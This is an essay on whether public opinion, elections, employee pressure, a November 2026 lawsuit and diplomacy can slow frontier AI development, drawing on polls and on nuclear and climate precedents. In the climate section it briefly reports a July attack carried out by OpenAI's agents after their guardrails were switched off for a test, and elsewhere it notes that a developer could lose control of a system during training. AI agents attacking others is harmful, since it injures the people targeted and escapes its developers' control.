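Large majorities still choose safety when a question mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The poll also found that 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara's *Voters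 say go slow on AI development* (2025).

However, these questions are weak tests. People who already think AI is developing too fast will see slower development as a benefit. The Fox question mentions China, but a voter could choose caution and assume the United States would stay ahead anyway. AP-NORC's poll gives some further evidence that competing with China is a lower priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But people could rate both goals highly, so they didn't have to choose between them.

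Support for a slowdown looks weaker when people have to choose among remedies. Anthropic asked people to pick the three actions that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Of the respondents, 47% chose legal liability for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth, but only 27% chose slowing AI development for safety. This may be because companies would pay for the more popular remedies, whereas a slowdown would delay AI's benefits for everyone. Nearly half the respondents named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI.

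Even a small personal cost can change poll answers. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. This cost came from building AI, so it made people less favourable to the industry. If people had to give something up for safety, they might become less favourable to that instead. Pollsters could test this better by asking whether people would still want a slowdown if it delayed a cancer treatment by two years, or if it meant a Chinese company would take the lead.

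Most Americans do not want to stop AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public wants to slow development but not stop it.

### Elections and law

Laws let voters influence every developer in their country, including those that don't care about their reputation. But this is slow. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, and in Gan's scenario a race at full speed lasts only 18 months. Politicians who fear losing votes may act sooner, but only if they think voters will remember AI on election day.

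In September 2026, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). It is less clear whether either party could win many votes by supporting them. When Quinnipiac asked which party would handle AI better, 42% chose the Democrats and 29% the Republicans. But AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, and 39% of adults chose it, compared with 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans.

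Laws that respond to voters will mostly address the harms that voters notice. Anthropic asked people about eight areas of AI policy, and a majority wanted more than a minimal role for government in only two, privacy and child safety. A legislator could satisfy many of these people with rules about chatbots for children, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Voters do seem willing to accept stronger rules. In a June poll reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), they chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI over every alternative offered. But people who choose a policy in a poll may not vote against a politician who opposes it.

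Concern about AI is also becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. AP-NORC still finds that majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, but the share is larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). If AI safety becomes one party's cause, a safety law may last only as long as that party holds power, as has happened with American membership of the Paris climate agreement.

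### Recruitment and resignations

Employees can pressure a company much faster than voters can, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. About two months after the protest became public, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

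OpenAI's staff acted even faster in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Altman. He was back within five days. The employees had defeated a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. Employees often own shares in their company, so a slowdown can cost them a lot of money.

This route is well suited to catastrophic risk because staff know about unreleased models and skipped tests long before the public does. But a worried researcher who resigns may leave behind a team less likely to object, and can do little about rival companies. The July 2026 staff statement on pacing avoided the problem of rivals by asking the government for help, but employers lose nothing if the government does not respond.

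Public opinion also affects recruitment. If talented graduates thought working on frontier AI was shameful, developers would have to pay them more or do without them. The effect would take years to build up, and it would be greatest where people can choose their employers and criticise them freely.

### Courts and the November 2026 lawsuit

Liability usually makes a company pay after it has harmed someone. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to act before harm occurs by blocking further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings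 that AI could threaten humanity.

Many people would think that a company shouldn't keep building something its own leaders consider a possible threat to everyone. The suit is meant to make that expectation a legal duty. A court order would also bind several leading developers at once, though not those in China.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under California's main law on unfair competition, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to show, ruling that resources they spend responding to the practice they object to can count as such a loss. But a judge may still decide that halting a whole technology is a job for legislators. Several of the same companies are also defendants in the September lawsuit that accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

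Courts can issue temporary orders within weeks, but final decisions often take years. A group of older Swiss women petitioned their government over its climate policy in 2016 and won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2024. If the California case gets past its early stages, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents, which could reveal risks that the companies have not made public. However, executives have a reason to stop issuing warnings if plaintiffs use those warnings as evidence against their companies.

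### Diplomatic standing

A government that lets its companies endanger the rest of the world may find it harder to win cooperation from other countries. In principle, this route fits the hazard externality best, because most of the bystanders live in other countries. But it is slow, and the penalty is often small, as it was when the United States left the Paris agreement.

Foreign governments may not want a slowdown. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI and to think it had more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. A government in Asia or Latin America could therefore gain more support at home by demanding access to AI than by demanding restraint. If Chinese opinion is similar to the Asian average, China's leaders are under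 less public pressure to slow down than American leaders.

### Why the norm against using nuclear weapons held

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This restraint was not inevitable. In 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets, just as one would use a bullet. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint since then, but it doesn't explain as well why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none.

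Other governments' reactions also mattered. When President Truman said in November 1950 that the United States was considering use of the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. An American president could see that using the bomb would damage alliances the country needed.

Public opinion alone would have been weak support for the norm against using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers but kill 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the strike. People might answer differently during a real war, but the result suggests that leaders have been more restrained than many voters would require. Decision-makers can hold a stronger norm than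 the public does, and a large majority in a poll doesn't guarantee that they hold one.

The norm against using nuclear weapons was easier to keep because everyone would know if a country broke it, and because a country could obey it without giving up its weapons or its place in the arms race. The second reason makes the norm a poor model for slowing AI development. The nuclear powers refrained from using these weapons, but they had built about 70,000 of them by 1986.

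A similar norm for AI might forbid companies and states from using AI agents to attack other people's computers. A norm against building more capable systems would be harder to keep, because it would require each developer to give up a possible lead. It might also matter more, since a developer could lose control of a system during training or testing, before anyone had decided to use it.

### What climate campaigners learned

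Climate politics shows that restraint can remain weak even when concern is widespread. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how the movement spent years publishing better graphs and rebutting sceptics, hoping that people who knew the facts would put pressure on governments. The movement also relied heavily on fear, which often caused denial and helplessness. Disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to changes in proportion to the problem.

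The essay uses Roman Krznaric's explanation that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. Climate campaigners had crises and ideas, but for a long time they lacked a strong enough movement. That began to change with school strikes, campaigns against investing in fossil fuels, and lawsuits like the one in Switzerland. This is one campaigner's interpretation, and cheaper solar power probably did more to reduce emissions than any of these.

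According to the essay, the reaction to the July attack by OpenAI's agents followed the same pattern. People were shocked, others replied that the company had deliberately switched off the guardrails for a test, and news coverage turned to other subjects. This account is a little too pessimistic, since OpenAI paused some of its training and the White House accord followed two months later. But the attack did not lead to a binding limit on capability, and no large public movement demanded one.

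The essay recommends talking more about the effects of AI that people notice in their own lives, such as those on children. This would probably attract more supporters, but they might be satisfied with laws on jobs and children that don't change the race between developers. Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking for measures that address both these effects and the race, such as independent testing before a company releases a model.

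People may also fail to act because they underestimate how many others agree with them. A survey of 125 countries by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but that respondents thought, on average, that only 43% of people in their country would. An opinion can't become a norm while most people who hold it think they are in a minority. Polls about AI could help by showing people that their concern is common.

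Coordination is easier for AI than for climate in one way, because a few companies and perhaps a dozen states matter most, rather than billions of emitters. But restraint is harder to argue for in AI because, as the essay also notes, people say AI could cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels.

### When people think a race is unavoidable

Many people want strict rules for AI but doubt they will get them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Yet half thought developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. This pessimism may discourage people from holding anyone responsible for the lack of rules.

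A similar belief among developers can help cause the race they fear. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race for dominance could make countries feel less secure, discourage them from cooperating, and push them to take shortcuts on safety, even if nobody had been racing before.

This could happen in the coordination game, where being careful is the better choice for a developer only if it thinks its rival will probably be careful too. If talk of an unavoidable race lowers its estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, the developer goes fast. The rival sees this and does the same, and both then have evidence that the talk was right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the talk would make no difference, because both developers would go fast anyway.

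Countries have raced against imaginary leads before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for them. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force.

As of 2026, developers are competing to build more capable AI, and a company or country that slowed down because it believed otherwise would put itself in danger. The evidence is weaker for the much stronger claim that a rival would keep racing even if everyone else agreed to stop. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would support a pause if their competitors joined, though neither has had to follow through.

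China's record on climate is another reason to be careful with such predictions. For years Beijing refused binding emissions targets, and many campaigners saw it as an obstacle. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. This doesn't prove that China would accept a limit on AI, because it had commercial reasons to make solar panels that it doesn't have for slowing AI. But a government that assumes China will never accept a limit has little reason to make an offer that would test that assumption.
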